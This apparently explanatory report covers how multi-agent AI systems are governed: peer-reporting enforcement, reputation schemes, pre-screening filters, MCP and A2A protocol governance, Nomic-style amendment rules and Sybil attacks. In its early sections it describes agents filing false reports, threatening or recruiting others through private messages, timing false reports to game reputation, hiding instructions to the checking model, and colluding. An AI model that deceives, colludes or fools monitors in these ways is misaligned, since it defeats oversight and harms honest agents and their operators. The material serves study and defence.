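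Any agent could report another, and the sanction was removal for the rest of the run. In the simplest version, one report was enough. Agents in the voting experiments described earlier never proposed paying to punish others, but here reporting was free and could eliminate a rival. Among marketers and chatbots, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports without being trained to, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, probably because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish. Agents prompted to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately that the fishery ended within three rounds.

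Ye and Steinhardt then tested four ways to make false reports less effective:

- Checked: a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the accused agent's recent actions and removes it only if it finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: the same check, but if the model rejects a report, it is the reporter that is removed.
- RepVote: each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting. The model checks an accused agent only when the reputations of those who have reported it add up to at least 2/3.
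- EscRepVote: the same as RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

An agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty),

where the penalty is *f* in RepVote and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*) in EscRepVote. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report triggers a check. After one false report, its reputation falls to 0.50 in RepVote and 0.33 in EscRepVote. After two, it needs 4 accurate reports to get back to 2/3 in RepVote and 18 in EscRepVote.

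The scores below measure how well each method removed violators while sparing innocent agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The 12 settings combine three environments with four kinds of bad agent. The last column averages the published checking costs over those settings, relative to Checked.

| Method | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Settings where it was best | Lowest score | Checking cost |
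|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0 | 0.74 | – |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.99 |

Ye and Steinhardt favour EscRepVote because it came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, particularly when prompts pushed agents to misuse reports, since those agents soon got themselves removed. But it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake, and among chatbots with fine-tuned bad agents it did worse than chance. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect has good reason to choose EscRepVote.

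The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40, not 2.76, among fine-tuned marketing agents, so gaps of about half a point could be chance. The scoring also treats an agent as a violator if it broke a norm at any time, so removing such an agent on a false charge counts as a success.

Reputation did little to reduce the number of model calls needed for monitoring. EscRepVote needed fewer calls than Checked in 8 settings, but the average was almost the same. The difference ranged from 37 per cent fewer calls to 71 per cent more, depending on the setting. Checks are still necessary, because without them bad agents could use reports to remove anyone.

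### Agents that plan, collude or return

The agents could see their last five rounds and adjust their tactics, but nobody trained them to beat the enforcement method. Ye and Steinhardt prove that in EscRepVote, an agent's reputation falls towards zero if a constant share of its reports are false. An agent that plans ahead can do better by building a good record first. In 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones in RepVote and 9 in EscRepVote without dropping below its starting reputation. On the shared processor, where each company has only three rivals, two or three well-timed false reports might be enough.

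Those reports would still have to fool the model that checks them. If it convicts an innocent agent in 5 per cent of checks, and the errors are independent, an innocent agent checked ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of being removed. An attacker could raise that chance by hiding instructions to the model in the reason it gives for a report. The study did not test this kind of attack.

Colluding agents can also pool their reputations. Two agents that have each fallen to 0.33 can still trigger a check by both reporting the same target. Ye and Steinhardt found rare cases in which bad agents used private messages to threaten a competitor or to recruit others to report one. Ye and Steinhardt did not model coordinated attacks, but they suggest having randomly chosen agents review one another and considering whether the reporter competes directly with the accused. Random selection would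 make it harder for colluders to choose their target. Neither idea has been tested experimentally.

Removal also depends on the agent staying away. An owner can bring back a copy under a new name, and in EscRepVote a newcomer has twice the reputation of an agent with one false report. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated three ways to treat a copy: as a new supplier, as extra capacity that belongs to the original owner, or as a successor that takes on the original's standing commitment but not its account balance. All 64 tasks ran identically under the three arrangements, which differed only in who owned the copy, who had to do the work and who got paid. Because every task succeeded, the simulation does not show what happens when a copy fails to do its duty.

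If the processor's operator attached reputation to the company instead of the agent, a copy would gain nothing. But one unreliable agent could then discredit accurate reports from all the company's other agents.

Rule changes would make all these methods riskier, but the norms in Ye and Steinhardt's runs never changed. The model that checks reports reads the last three rounds of actions. Just after an amendment, it would need to judge some of those actions by the old text and others by the new. With only the new text, it could remove agents for acts that were legal at the time. An honest agent still working from the old text would file a report that counted as false, and in EscRepVote would then need six accurate reports to recover. The operator could freeze reputations for the first few rounds after each amendment, but dishonest agents could then file false reports during those rounds without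 losing reputation.

### Checking acts in advance

An operator can avoid the need for accusations by screening acts before they take effect. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests this on persuasion. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, designs campaigns to make 80 simulated agents cooperate more. Every ten steps, the system receives six candidate campaigns, some written to break the rules. A filter rejects any that use fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceed a limit on intensity. The system chooses from the rest by weighing expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It then weakens the chosen campaign by 30 per cent and makes its effects fade faster.

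| | No rules | Filter only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity of information | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| All four multiplied | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The rules reduce cooperation but improve the combined score. Much of this follows from how de Curtò and de Zarzà built the simulation. The 80 agents are equations, and a campaign's influence raises cooperation in one formula and lowers autonomy in another, so any weaker campaign would preserve more autonomy. They also did not compare the results with leaving the agents alone. Without a campaign, about 65 per cent of the agents would cooperate, given their initial dispositions. If the other three scores were then perfect, the combined score would be 0.65, about the same as for a campaign with no rules.

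The evidence that the steps after the filter improve the results is weak. Over five repetitions, the full system averaged 0.737 and the filter alone 0.726, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter rejected 23 of 60 candidates, and all 23 exceeded the intensity limit. The bans on fear and misleading claims, which are harder to interpret, were therefore never the only reason for a rejection.

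Screening makes it easier to change the rules, because the filter can check each new act against the current text. De Curtò and de Zarzà's system also logs the reason for each rejection, which a planner could then challenge. But a campaign approved under the old rules may keep influencing agents after a new rule bans it, so the operator also has to decide whether to withdraw earlier approvals. The filter can also check only what passes through it, so the processor's operator can screen requests for jobs but not a private deal between two companies to report a third.

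### The answer and the appeal

Company D has still not had a chance to answer. None of Ye and Steinhardt's methods includes a hearing, and an accused agent does not learn who reported it. Secrecy protects reporters from revenge, but a hearing can reveal facts that a check of recent actions would miss. For instance, D could show that it booked its job before the vote.

If D loses, it may appeal. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, appeals kept more members in the institution but let some cheats escape punishment, because the only test was whether a member had a clean recent record. An appeal that re-examines the facts needs a judge that makes different mistakes from the first one. If each judge wrongly convicts 5 per cent of innocent agents and the judges' errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent of innocent agents will lose both times. If the same model reads the same log again, it will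 probably repeat most of its errors. A different model may disagree only because it interprets the word "fairly" differently, so the companies need to decide in advance whose interpretation prevails.

The appeal should use the version of the rule that applied at the time of the original act. If the companies replace "fairly" with a 30-minute limit on Thursday, that limit should not count against D on Friday. Repealing the fairness rule leaves D's conviction in place, but annulling the rule also cancels the conviction.

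Mistaken sanctions are also easier to correct when they are reversible. The processor's operator can refund a fine, but an agent removed after round 5 of 15 and reinstated after round 10 has lost a third of the run. Ye and Steinhardt mention temporary suspension and limits on activity as milder sanctions that future research could study. If D broke the new rule, it did so an hour after the rule came into force. A warning would do D little harm and would show the other companies how the adjudicator interprets "fairly" before they book their own mornings.

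## How developers maintain and change shared protocols

The four companies can replace their queueing rule in an evening, but they can't rewrite the protocols that connect their agents. Suppose the agents submit jobs to the processor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and trade slots through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's machines may fetch the same kit every day, but both protocols are used far beyond any single operator.

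Nobody can switch all these systems to a new version at once, because maintainers only publish the specification and each company decides when to install software that follows it. A change can therefore pass every vote and still go unused. For example, MCP has labels for a piece of content's intended audience and importance, but the maintainers acknowledge in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap that most implementers have not adopted them.

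### From proposal to release

In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs, modelled on the proposals that programmers write to change the Python language. Bug fixes and clarifications don't need one. Under the latest Model Context Protocol guidelines, a change to the protocol goes through these steps:

1. The author takes the idea to a working group and builds a prototype that reviewers can run. A design without code is not enough.
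2. The working group agrees to sponsor the proposal. If no group does so within 180 days, the proposal becomes dormant until the author finds a sponsor.
3. The sponsor submits it to the Core Maintainers, a small group that steers the specification. They review proposals in a window that opens six months before each release.
4. The Core Maintainers vote over seven days. The proposal passes if more than half of them support it, and fails if more than half oppose it. Otherwise it goes back for revision.
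5. The author writes the specification text and completes a working implementation. If the change affects how software behaves, somebody also has to write a test for it.
6. The sponsor marks the proposal final, and it goes into the next release.

Abstentions and absences do not count as support, whereas in Artikis's procedure a seconded proposal takes effect if nobody objects. If a proposal changes materially during the vote, it returns to review and the earlier votes lapse, so nobody can win support for one text and then publish another. An earlier version of Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* was looser, as it had the Core Maintainers decide at their fortnightly meetings and gave no voting threshold.

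The maintainers now plan a release every six months. They moved the next one from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and accepted proposals must be complete by mid-January. A proposal that misses that deadline has to wait for the release planned for September.

Before this schedule, changes could move quickly. The table uses the dates in the Model Context Protocol index of proposals.

| Change released on 28 July 2026 | Date of proposal | Weeks to release |
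|---|---|---|
| Requests no longer depend on an opening handshake | 18 June 2025 | 58 |
| Explicit labels replace hidden session records | 11 March 2026 | 20 |
| Clients can store lists of tools for reuse | 9 April 2026 | 16 |
| Three older features become deprecated | 14 April 2026 | 15 |

The maintainers probably spent less than the full 58 weeks formally considering whether to remove the handshake. A proposal takes its number from the request to add it to the specification, and this one's number falls between those of proposals dated March and April 2026. The formal proposal therefore probably appeared only a few months before the release, though the idea may date from 2025.

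Agent2Agent (A2A) has a less detailed procedure. According to an undated copy of its governance rules, developers should discuss significant changes in its public code repository with adequate notice, but the rules do not specify how much. A steering committee tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot.

### Who can decide and who can veto

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two Lead Maintainers and six other Core Maintainers. All eight can vote on proposals, so five votes are enough to pass one. Under the MCP governance document, the Lead Maintainers can also veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other six. The document calls the Lead Maintainers' role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common term in open-source projects.

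The rules for changing these powers are stricter. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance structure. After at least five days for comment, two-thirds of the Core Maintainers (six of the eight) must approve it. LF Projects, a company the Linux Foundation uses to host open-source projects, must also agree. The six Core Maintainers who are not Lead Maintainers have enough votes to pass an amendment limiting the veto, but they cannot propose one, and the Lead Maintainers could replace them before a vote. In Ostrom's terms, the protocol is the operational level, the proposal process is the collective-choice level and the governance document is the constitutional level.

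The Model Context Protocol project had been running for some time before it added its amendment procedure. According to the December 2025 proposal for the procedure, the earlier rules named two Lead Maintainers but had no provision for either leaving. One of the two has since stepped down, and in April 2026 the project announced Den Delimarsky as a Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

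Under the Model Context Protocol proposal on testing, if a developer and the people who maintain the tests disagree about what a requirement means, either side can ask the Core Maintainers for a ruling. Because the Core Maintainers also write the specification, their rulings are quick and probably true to the drafters' intentions, but a developer who thinks that they have changed their minds has no independent judge to appeal to.

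Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each appoint one employee to A2A's eight-member committee. At least half the members must attend a meeting for the committee to make decisions, and most decisions need a majority of those present. If only four attend, three can decide. An electronic vote needs five of the eight. These arrangements apply for an 18-month start-up phase, after which the committee chooses how to fill its seats. Google handed the project over in June 2025, so that phase should end around December 2026.

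The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives maintainer seats to individuals, who keep them when they change jobs. To be promoted, candidates must show that they can put the project's interests above an employer's. A maintainer who votes against an employer's wishes might lose the job but will keep the seat. In A2A, by contrast, a company can remove and replace its delegate at any time.

### The Linux Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation

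The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects used by competing companies. When it took on A2A, its director said in the announcement that the move would ensure the protocol's "long-term neutrality". In December 2025, it set up the Agentic AI Foundation with MCP as one of its first projects (Linux Foundation, 2025). A2A joined on 17 August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that placing the two protocols together could make it easier for businesses to choose between AI providers.

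The new Agentic AI Foundation has eight members in its top tier, Platinum: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation lists the tier's price as 350,000 dollars and says all places are taken. According to the foundation, each Platinum member gets a seat on the governing board, influence over the budget and the choice of new projects, and one representative on the technical committee that reviews those projects. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members and its board chair came from AWS, according to Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*.

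Membership in the foundation does not come with a vote on MCP's specification, because each project keeps its own procedure for technical changes. The foundation can influence protocols indirectly, by deciding which projects receive money and publicity and whether to accept a rival protocol as another project. AWS, Google and Microsoft are Platinum members and also hold three of the eight seats on A2A's committee.

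### When two parties use different versions

Before July 2026, an MCP client (the software that acts for an agent) and a server (the software that offers tools) had to agree on one version in an opening handshake. The Model Context Protocol rules now apply the check to every request:

1. The client sends a request that names the version it is using, such as 2026-07-28.
2. If the server supports that version, it handles the request.
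3. If not, it rejects the request and lists the versions it supports.
4. The client tries again with a version from the list that it also supports.
5. If they have none in common, the client can only report an error to its user.

A client can also ask for the list before it sends anything else. Suppose company A's agent supports only 2026-07-28, and the processor's operator moves to the March 2027 version and switches the old one off. The agent then can't add jobs to the queue until somebody at company A updates its software.

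Checking the protocol version of every request makes it easier to spread work over many machines, because no machine has to store earlier exchanges. But a server upgraded partway through a task can reject a request after accepting earlier ones. Operators can prevent this by supporting both the old and new versions until all work in progress has finished.

In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that describes the agent and lists the connections it offers in order of preference, with the protocol version for each. The client picks the first connection it can use, and if it can use none of them, it can't connect. The client must state the version in every request, and an agent treats a request without one as version 0.3. This default accommodates clients written before the rule existed, but a newer client that omits the version may get an error from an agent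 that supports only 1.0.

The Agora protocol lets agents fall back on natural language when a format fails. MCP and A2A have no such fallback, so a mismatch stops the work but is easy to notice. Their version numbers also identify a specification less precisely than Agora's hashes do. MCP's maintainers change the version number only when a revision would break existing software, so two parties can both support version 2026-07-28 while only one has features added later.

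### How old features and versions retire

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a formal policy for retiring features since 2026. Each feature is now active, deprecated or removed. To deprecate one, a developer needs an accepted proposal that tells users how to replace it or states that no replacement is needed. Under the proposal that set out the policy, any named replacement must already be in the specification or enter it in the same release.

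Under the Model Context Protocol policy, a deprecated feature stays for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The next release can then remove it, but the Core Maintainers may keep it longer. The release planned for March 2027 is too early to remove the features deprecated on 28 July 2026, so they should last until at least September 2027. The maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days if a feature has a flaw that nobody can fix in place, and attackers are exploiting the flaw or a published security advisory describes it.

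The maintainers have not yet removed anything under this policy. The July release notes give users of an old connection method a year to switch, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features sets the earliest removal at three months after the policy became final. A cautious developer would plan for the shorter period. The July release also retired the opening handshake, so older clients can use the handshake only with servers that still support earlier versions. Developers may miss such changes because each version has its own permanent documentation. Zuplo, a company that sells tools for managing such connections, warns that a web search can lead to guidance three revisions old.

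An unofficial copy of the Agent2Agent (A2A) specification advises keeping an old name until at least the next major version after its replacement appears. How long users have to switch therefore depends on how soon the committee publishes that version.

A2A 1.0 changed the message format used in version 0.3. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains that such a change is simple in an isolated system but difficult when separate teams maintain the agents and update them at different times. An agent can ease the transition by listing both versions on its card. The developers of A2A's Java kit first decided against this, and Quarkus, the project that announced the kit, defended the decision as a way to avoid carrying old designs forward. The final kit nevertheless supports 0.3, as Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* shows.

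### A dispute over authorisation

One early dispute in MCP concerned authorisation, which determines whether an agent may act on a person's account. MCP uses OAuth, which lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server checks who the person is and issues a token, which the app sends to gain access to the service.

The MCP revision of March 2025 gave each MCP server two roles, issuing tokens and checking them. The following month, Aaron Parecki, an OAuth specialist, publicly argued that an MCP server should only check tokens, because companies usually already have a central system for issuing them. The maintainers separated the two roles in the revision of June 2025, twelve weeks after the March one.

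An authorisation server still needed a way to recognise an app it had never encountered. Under the existing method, Dynamic Client Registration, each authorisation server creates a record for the app when it registers. A proposal dated 7 July 2025 described an alternative, Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the app publishes one file describing itself and uses the file's web address as its identity everywhere. Authorisation servers then don't have to store a record for every app. However, the identity belongs to whoever controls the web address, so a developer who loses the address loses the identity too.

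The new method entered the specification in November 2025, about 20 weeks after the proposal. In July 2026, the maintainers deprecated the old method and fixed a fault in it that had caused some authorisation servers to reject desktop and command-line apps. If they remove the old method at the first ordinary opportunity, in September 2027, the change will have taken about 26 months from proposal to removal. These dates show when the specification changed, but companies may have switched earlier or still rely on the old method.

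Authorisation in MCP is not settled, because the rules are designed for cases where a person with a browser is present to give consent. The caller may now be an agent that works overnight, or one that creates other agents and should give them fewer rights than it has. The roadmap lists this as a priority, and the maintainers are forming a working group on agents' identities.

### What the protocols leave open

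Under A2A, company B's agent can ask company C's agent to give up a morning slot, and C's agent can accept, refuse or ask for more information. A2A defines nine states for a task, including "completed", "failed" and "rejected", and treats some actions as errors, such as cancelling a finished task. But every message may still have the correct form even if C's agent marks the task as completed without giving up the slot.

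A2A assumes that an agent cannot see another agent's tools, memory, model or plans. Ghumare describes this as the main difference from MCP. This opacity lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but B's agent must then judge C's by what it delivers. The agent card helps little, because C writes it and a digital signature can confirm only that it came from C.

Both protocols therefore mostly don't cover what agents owe each other once they have connected. Neither specifies whether short jobs should go first, who is liable for a broken promise or what sanction follows. The companies have to add these rules through a contract, a shared constitution or the operator's own code.

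The protocols include some duties, mostly about security. An A2A agent can notify a client by sending a message to a web address the client has registered. The specification advises agents to refuse addresses inside private networks, so that a client cannot trick an agent into attacking someone else's system. This protects third parties that never agreed to use A2A. The contracts between agents described earlier did not protect such third parties.

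### Drafts and standards

MCP and A2A are specifications that companies adopt voluntarily. Both build on the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews it. A draft that completes the process becomes a numbered RFC, although not every RFC is a standard.

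The July 2026 release of MCP applies one of these published standards, RFC 9207. A client now has to check which authorisation server answered it, so that an attacker can't pass off one server's answer as another's. For agents that delegate work, the maintainers plan to build on RFC 8693, which covers exchanging one token for another. They are coordinating this with two IETF working groups, one on OAuth and one on the identity of software that runs without a person present.

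When MCP adopted Client ID Metadata Documents in November 2025, the IETF's specification for them was still a draft. Adopting the draft gave developers a solution sooner, but the IETF could still change the text after they had built software on it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, hosts a community group on agent protocols. Anyone can join the group, and its reports are not W3C standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month it also published for comment a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. A concept paper is an early step towards guidance and does not bind companies.

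### Who should control the protocols

The maintainers justify concentrated authority as a way to keep the protocol coherent. MCP's working groups have developed several ways to handle long-running tasks, and the roadmap warns that a server could end up with three solutions for the same situation, each with its own way to cancel the work. Somebody has to choose between them or make them fit together. The July release also suggests that a small group can act fast. The maintainers replaced the core of the protocol within about a year of the first proposal, although the change forced users to rewrite software.

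The same authority lets the Core Maintainers set the agenda through the roadmap they write. Proposals outside its priorities wait longer and need a stronger justification. The maintainers say they have little time for reviews, which is a fair reason to set priorities. But a proposal that never reaches a vote still fails, and the reasons are less well documented than if it had been voted down.

Critics can argue that this arrangement favors large vendors. A company with many engineers can more easily build prototypes, attend working groups and keep a proposal moving for months. Eight technology companies hold all the seats on A2A's committee. The four companies on the shared processor could join a discussion there, but they would have no vote on a change that broke their agents.

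People whose data passes between agents are less directly involved in the decision. They can submit proposals like anyone else, but few could write the code that MCP requires. MCP's review criteria cover the prototype, benefit to MCP's users and developers, community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles, but do not mention effects on people outside that community. The makeup of the governing bodies might help explain the lack of privacy safeguards that Sander and colleagues found, but their comparison did not test this.

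A protocol is useful only if other agents also use it, which weakens the defense that anyone who dislikes a decision can copy the open specifications and start a rival version. A large cloud provider might persuade its customers to adopt its version, but the four companies would mostly cut themselves off from other agents if they started one.

The governance rules show who could dominate these projects, but not whether anyone does. For a better test, a researcher could use MCP's public records to find out where proposal writers work, then check whether proposals from large vendors pass more often or more quickly than others. The comparison would have to account for differences in quality and for proposals that never found a sponsor.

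The maintainers could give outsiders more influence without adding seats. Every MCP proposal must already include a section on security implications, even if only to state that there are none. A similar section on people who use agents or appear in their data would make authors consider them before the vote and give objectors a specific claim to challenge.

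## Which changes agents should not make alone

In 1982 the philosopher Peter Suber invented Nomic, the rule-changing game on which Hota and Jokinen loosely based their voting experiment. Players take turns proposing a rule change, everybody votes on it, and the proposer then rolls a die for points. The game begins with 29 rules, of which 13 are "mutable" and 16 are "immutable". Changing a mutable rule takes a unanimous vote at first, but a simple majority is enough after two rounds of turns, unless the players decide otherwise. To change an immutable rule, players must first vote unanimously to make it mutable, which Suber calls transmutation, and then amend it like any other mutable rule.

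Suber's immutable rules are entrenched, so the ordinary amendment procedure cannot change them. Suber wanted to stop a brief wave of enthusiasm from undoing a structure that took much longer to build. For the same reason, an immutable rule overrides any mutable rule that conflicts with it. Suppose the four companies entrench a rule that each of them gets some processor time every morning. If a mutable rule that short jobs always go first could override it, a majority could deprive the company with long jobs of its morning time without changing the entrenched rule.

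Nomic also shows how easily a designer can leave a gap. The rule that every player may vote is immutable, but the rule that each player has exactly one vote is mutable. Once a majority is enough to amend a mutable rule, three of five players could amend the second rule to give the other two no votes, then vote "unanimously" to unprotect whatever they like. The other two could object that they are still eligible voters and never agreed. One player would judge the dispute, and the others could overrule that judge only if they all agreed. Entrenching the required majority therefore gives little protection unless the designer also entrenches who votes and how much each vote counts.

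### A rule that authorises its own amendment

Nomic lets players use an amendment rule to change that same rule. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this is logically impossible. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's argument, which would run as follows on the shared processor:

1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, all four companies agree to it.
2. All four companies agree to a new amendment rule, under which an amendment is valid if, and only if, three companies agree to it.
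3. The new amendment rule is therefore valid.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because each of the two rules is meant to be the only test of a valid amendment. Ross argues that the contradiction remains even if the rules are never in force at the same time, because the new rule still gets its authority from the old one, so somebody has to derive it from a rule that excludes it.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) accepts that using a constitution's amendment clause to amend that clause involves a contradiction, but denies that this makes the change unlawful. According to Suber, 47 of the 50 American states have made such changes, and no court has struck any of them down. If Ross were right, nobody could ever lawfully change a system's highest amendment rule, which Suber finds harder to accept than the contradiction. On this view,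 law is whatever people accept as law.

The contradiction is even less of a problem in software, where a program counts the votes under the old threshold and then stores the new one, without deriving either rule from the other. But software can make a rule much harder to escape. Courts have typically approved changes to laws that prohibited their own amendment, whereas code that blocks a change keeps blocking it even if everyone now accepts the change. The fixed top level in Artikis's design would hold in this way. In practice, though, a person can usually change a rule that agents cannot, and somebody with access to the server could rewrite that top level.

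Agents might also try to make a rule permanent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a "self-embracing" power to make law, which can permanently limit itself, from a "continuing" power, which cannot. With a self-embracing power, the four agents could vote to make the queue permanent, and no later vote could undo it. An operator has good reason to give them only a continuing power. Nomic starts with a similar safeguard, an immutable rule that some changes must always remain possible, although the players can eventually repeal that rule too.

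A German philosopher wrote to Suber that players should not be able to amend the rule requiring them to obey the rules. Suber disagreed, and thought that players who repeal it deserve the consequences. That is reasonable for a game, because the players chose to join and can always forfeit. But the people whose data the companies process on the shared machine did not choose to take part. A designer therefore has to decide which rules the agents may not change by an ordinary vote, and who may lift that protection.

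Entrenching too much also makes it hard to tell whether people accept the rules. Suber (1990) points out in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* that using an amendment procedure, or not using it, indicates consent only if the procedure is fair and neither too difficult nor too easy. If every change on the processor needs unanimity and no rule changes for a year, the operator cannot conclude that the companies are satisfied.

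### Whose instructions prevail

A vote by the agents is only one source of the rules that each agent follows. A deployed agent is subject to at least four layers:

| Layer | Example on the shared processor | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's published rules for its model | The model must not help with certain attacks | Mainly through training |
| The deployer's instructions | Company A's agent must not reveal customer names | Company A's prompt |
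| The operator's environment rules | No agent may hold the processor for more than an hour | Notices, tools and blocking code |
| The agents' own agreements | Short jobs go first on Mondays | Messages between agents |

Two large developers have published an order of precedence for instructions to their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions of late 2025, puts "root" rules first, which nobody who uses the model can override. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the "developer", instructions from the user, and default guidelines. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on the model, which is the deployer in the table above. Text from tools, files and quotations has no authority unless somebody with authority delegates some to it.

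Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is written for a single model, unlike the shared constitutions described earlier. It generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (again meaning deployers), then to users. This ranking is not strict, because users keep some protections that deployers cannot remove. Claude should treat instructions from other agents as information unless it works for those agents. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user.

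Neither order has a separate place for whoever runs a shared environment. On a plain reading, a new queueing rule reaches company A's agent as text from a tool or a message from another agent, and binds it only if company A has told it to comply in its prompt. The same is true of a rule the agents pass by vote. Each company therefore has to delegate some authority in its prompt, and should limit how much. If company A writes "follow whatever the agents decide", its rivals' agents can instruct its agent by majority vote.

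A party can also control what happens even when its instructions rank lower. Company A's prompt may outrank the operator's notice, but the operator's code can still block company A's job. The operator still cannot make the agent do what its developer forbids. Suppose the agents vote to exchange customer records to predict job lengths better. Company A's agent refuses, as its prompt requires, and the other agents fine it for breaking the new rule, which punishes company A for protecting its customers. The companies could prevent this by denying the agents the institutional power to pass rules that conflict with a deployer's published limits. Company A could abuse that exception by publishing a limit against waiting in the queue, so the companies would also have to agree on which limits count.

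### Why one agent, one vote fails

Suppose each of the four companies has one agent, each agent has one vote, and company D is alone in wanting long jobs to go first. It loses by 3 votes to 1. Company D then starts three copies of its agent and wins by 4 to 3. If *m* votes oppose a proposal and it needs a share *q* of all votes, the number of supporting agents it needs is at least

*qm* ÷ (1 − *q*).

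With three opponents and a threshold of 75 per cent, company D needs 9 agents to win the vote. At 90 per cent it needs 27. If the threshold is raised, company D only has to make a few more copies, but an honest proposal becomes much harder to pass. Only a unanimity rule stops company D from winning this way, and that rule gives every company a veto. If the other companies make copies too, the one that can afford the most agents wins.

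In a Sybil attack, one participant uses many identities. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces the name to a 2002 paper by Douceur. Agents make the attack easier. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that anyone can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. Systems that check whether each voter is a separate person use biometrics or social connections, which agents do not have.

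One remedy is to give newcomers very little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which describes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, shows that *m* extra identities add at most weight proportional to *m* × *w*<sub>min</sub>, where *w*<sub>min</sub> is the weight of a new identity. To gain more, an identity must make contributions that genuine reviewers accept. Suppose the companies' established agents each have a weight of 1 and a new one has 0.01. Company D now needs 201 copies to outvote the other three, because 1 + 201 × 0.01 is just over 3. It could start that many with a short program, and the paper acknowledges that its bound does not protect against thousands of easily created identities. It recommends additional measures, such as limiting how quickly new identities can be added.

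A system could instead discount votes that look alike. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* argues that comparing reports cannot reliably show which ones come from copies. Independent observers may write the same report, and one observer may reword one report in many ways. Companies B and C might honestly give the same reason for wanting short jobs to go first, and the system would count their votes as one. Company D could have each of its copies give a different reason.

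Attaching votes to accountable owners would be more robust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes at most one root credential per person, with every agent visibly linked to the person responsible for it. If all of an agent's endorsements come from identities with the same owner, other agents can disregard them. On the shared processor, company D could run a thousand agents and still have one vote.

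Owners can also try to get around this. A credential for each person does not limit a company with 500 employees who are willing to lend it theirs, so the processor's membership rules should count companies and treat subsidiaries as part of their parent. A company might also deny responsibility for an agent, one of the threats that *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists. Whoever keeps the register of owners also has influence over every vote. Such a register would be hard to avoid, but the companies could at least let members inspect it and appeal against its entries.

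Giving each owner an equal vote may not be fair either. A company that runs 90 per cent of the jobs would have the same say as one that runs 1 per cent. Votes in proportion to use would correct that but let the largest user decide everything. The companies should choose between these rules themselves, because giving each agent a vote only hides the choice.

The definition of a participant can decide a vote even when nobody cheats. Gurney and Morstatter's simulation of copied agents ended with 40 participants when each copy counted as a new supplier or a successor, but only 24 when copies counted as extra capacity, although the 64 tasks were the same. Eight participants were customers in each version. The simulation had no votes, but if each participant had one, the suppliers would have held 32 of 40 votes (80 per cent) in the first case and 16 of 24 (67 per cent) in the second. With a 75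 per cent threshold, the suppliers could have imposed a rule on the customers only in the first case.

Tying votes to owners does not make the votes independent either. Törnberg warns that agents that look independent may share a model and its systematic errors. If all four companies use the same model, a vote of 4 to 0 may reflect a single error that all four agents share. Törnberg would record which model each agent uses and collect each agent's assessment before it sees the others'. The owners' votes can then stay equal, and anyone who treats the result as evidence knows how much to discount it.

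### Keeping authority constant through copying and rollback

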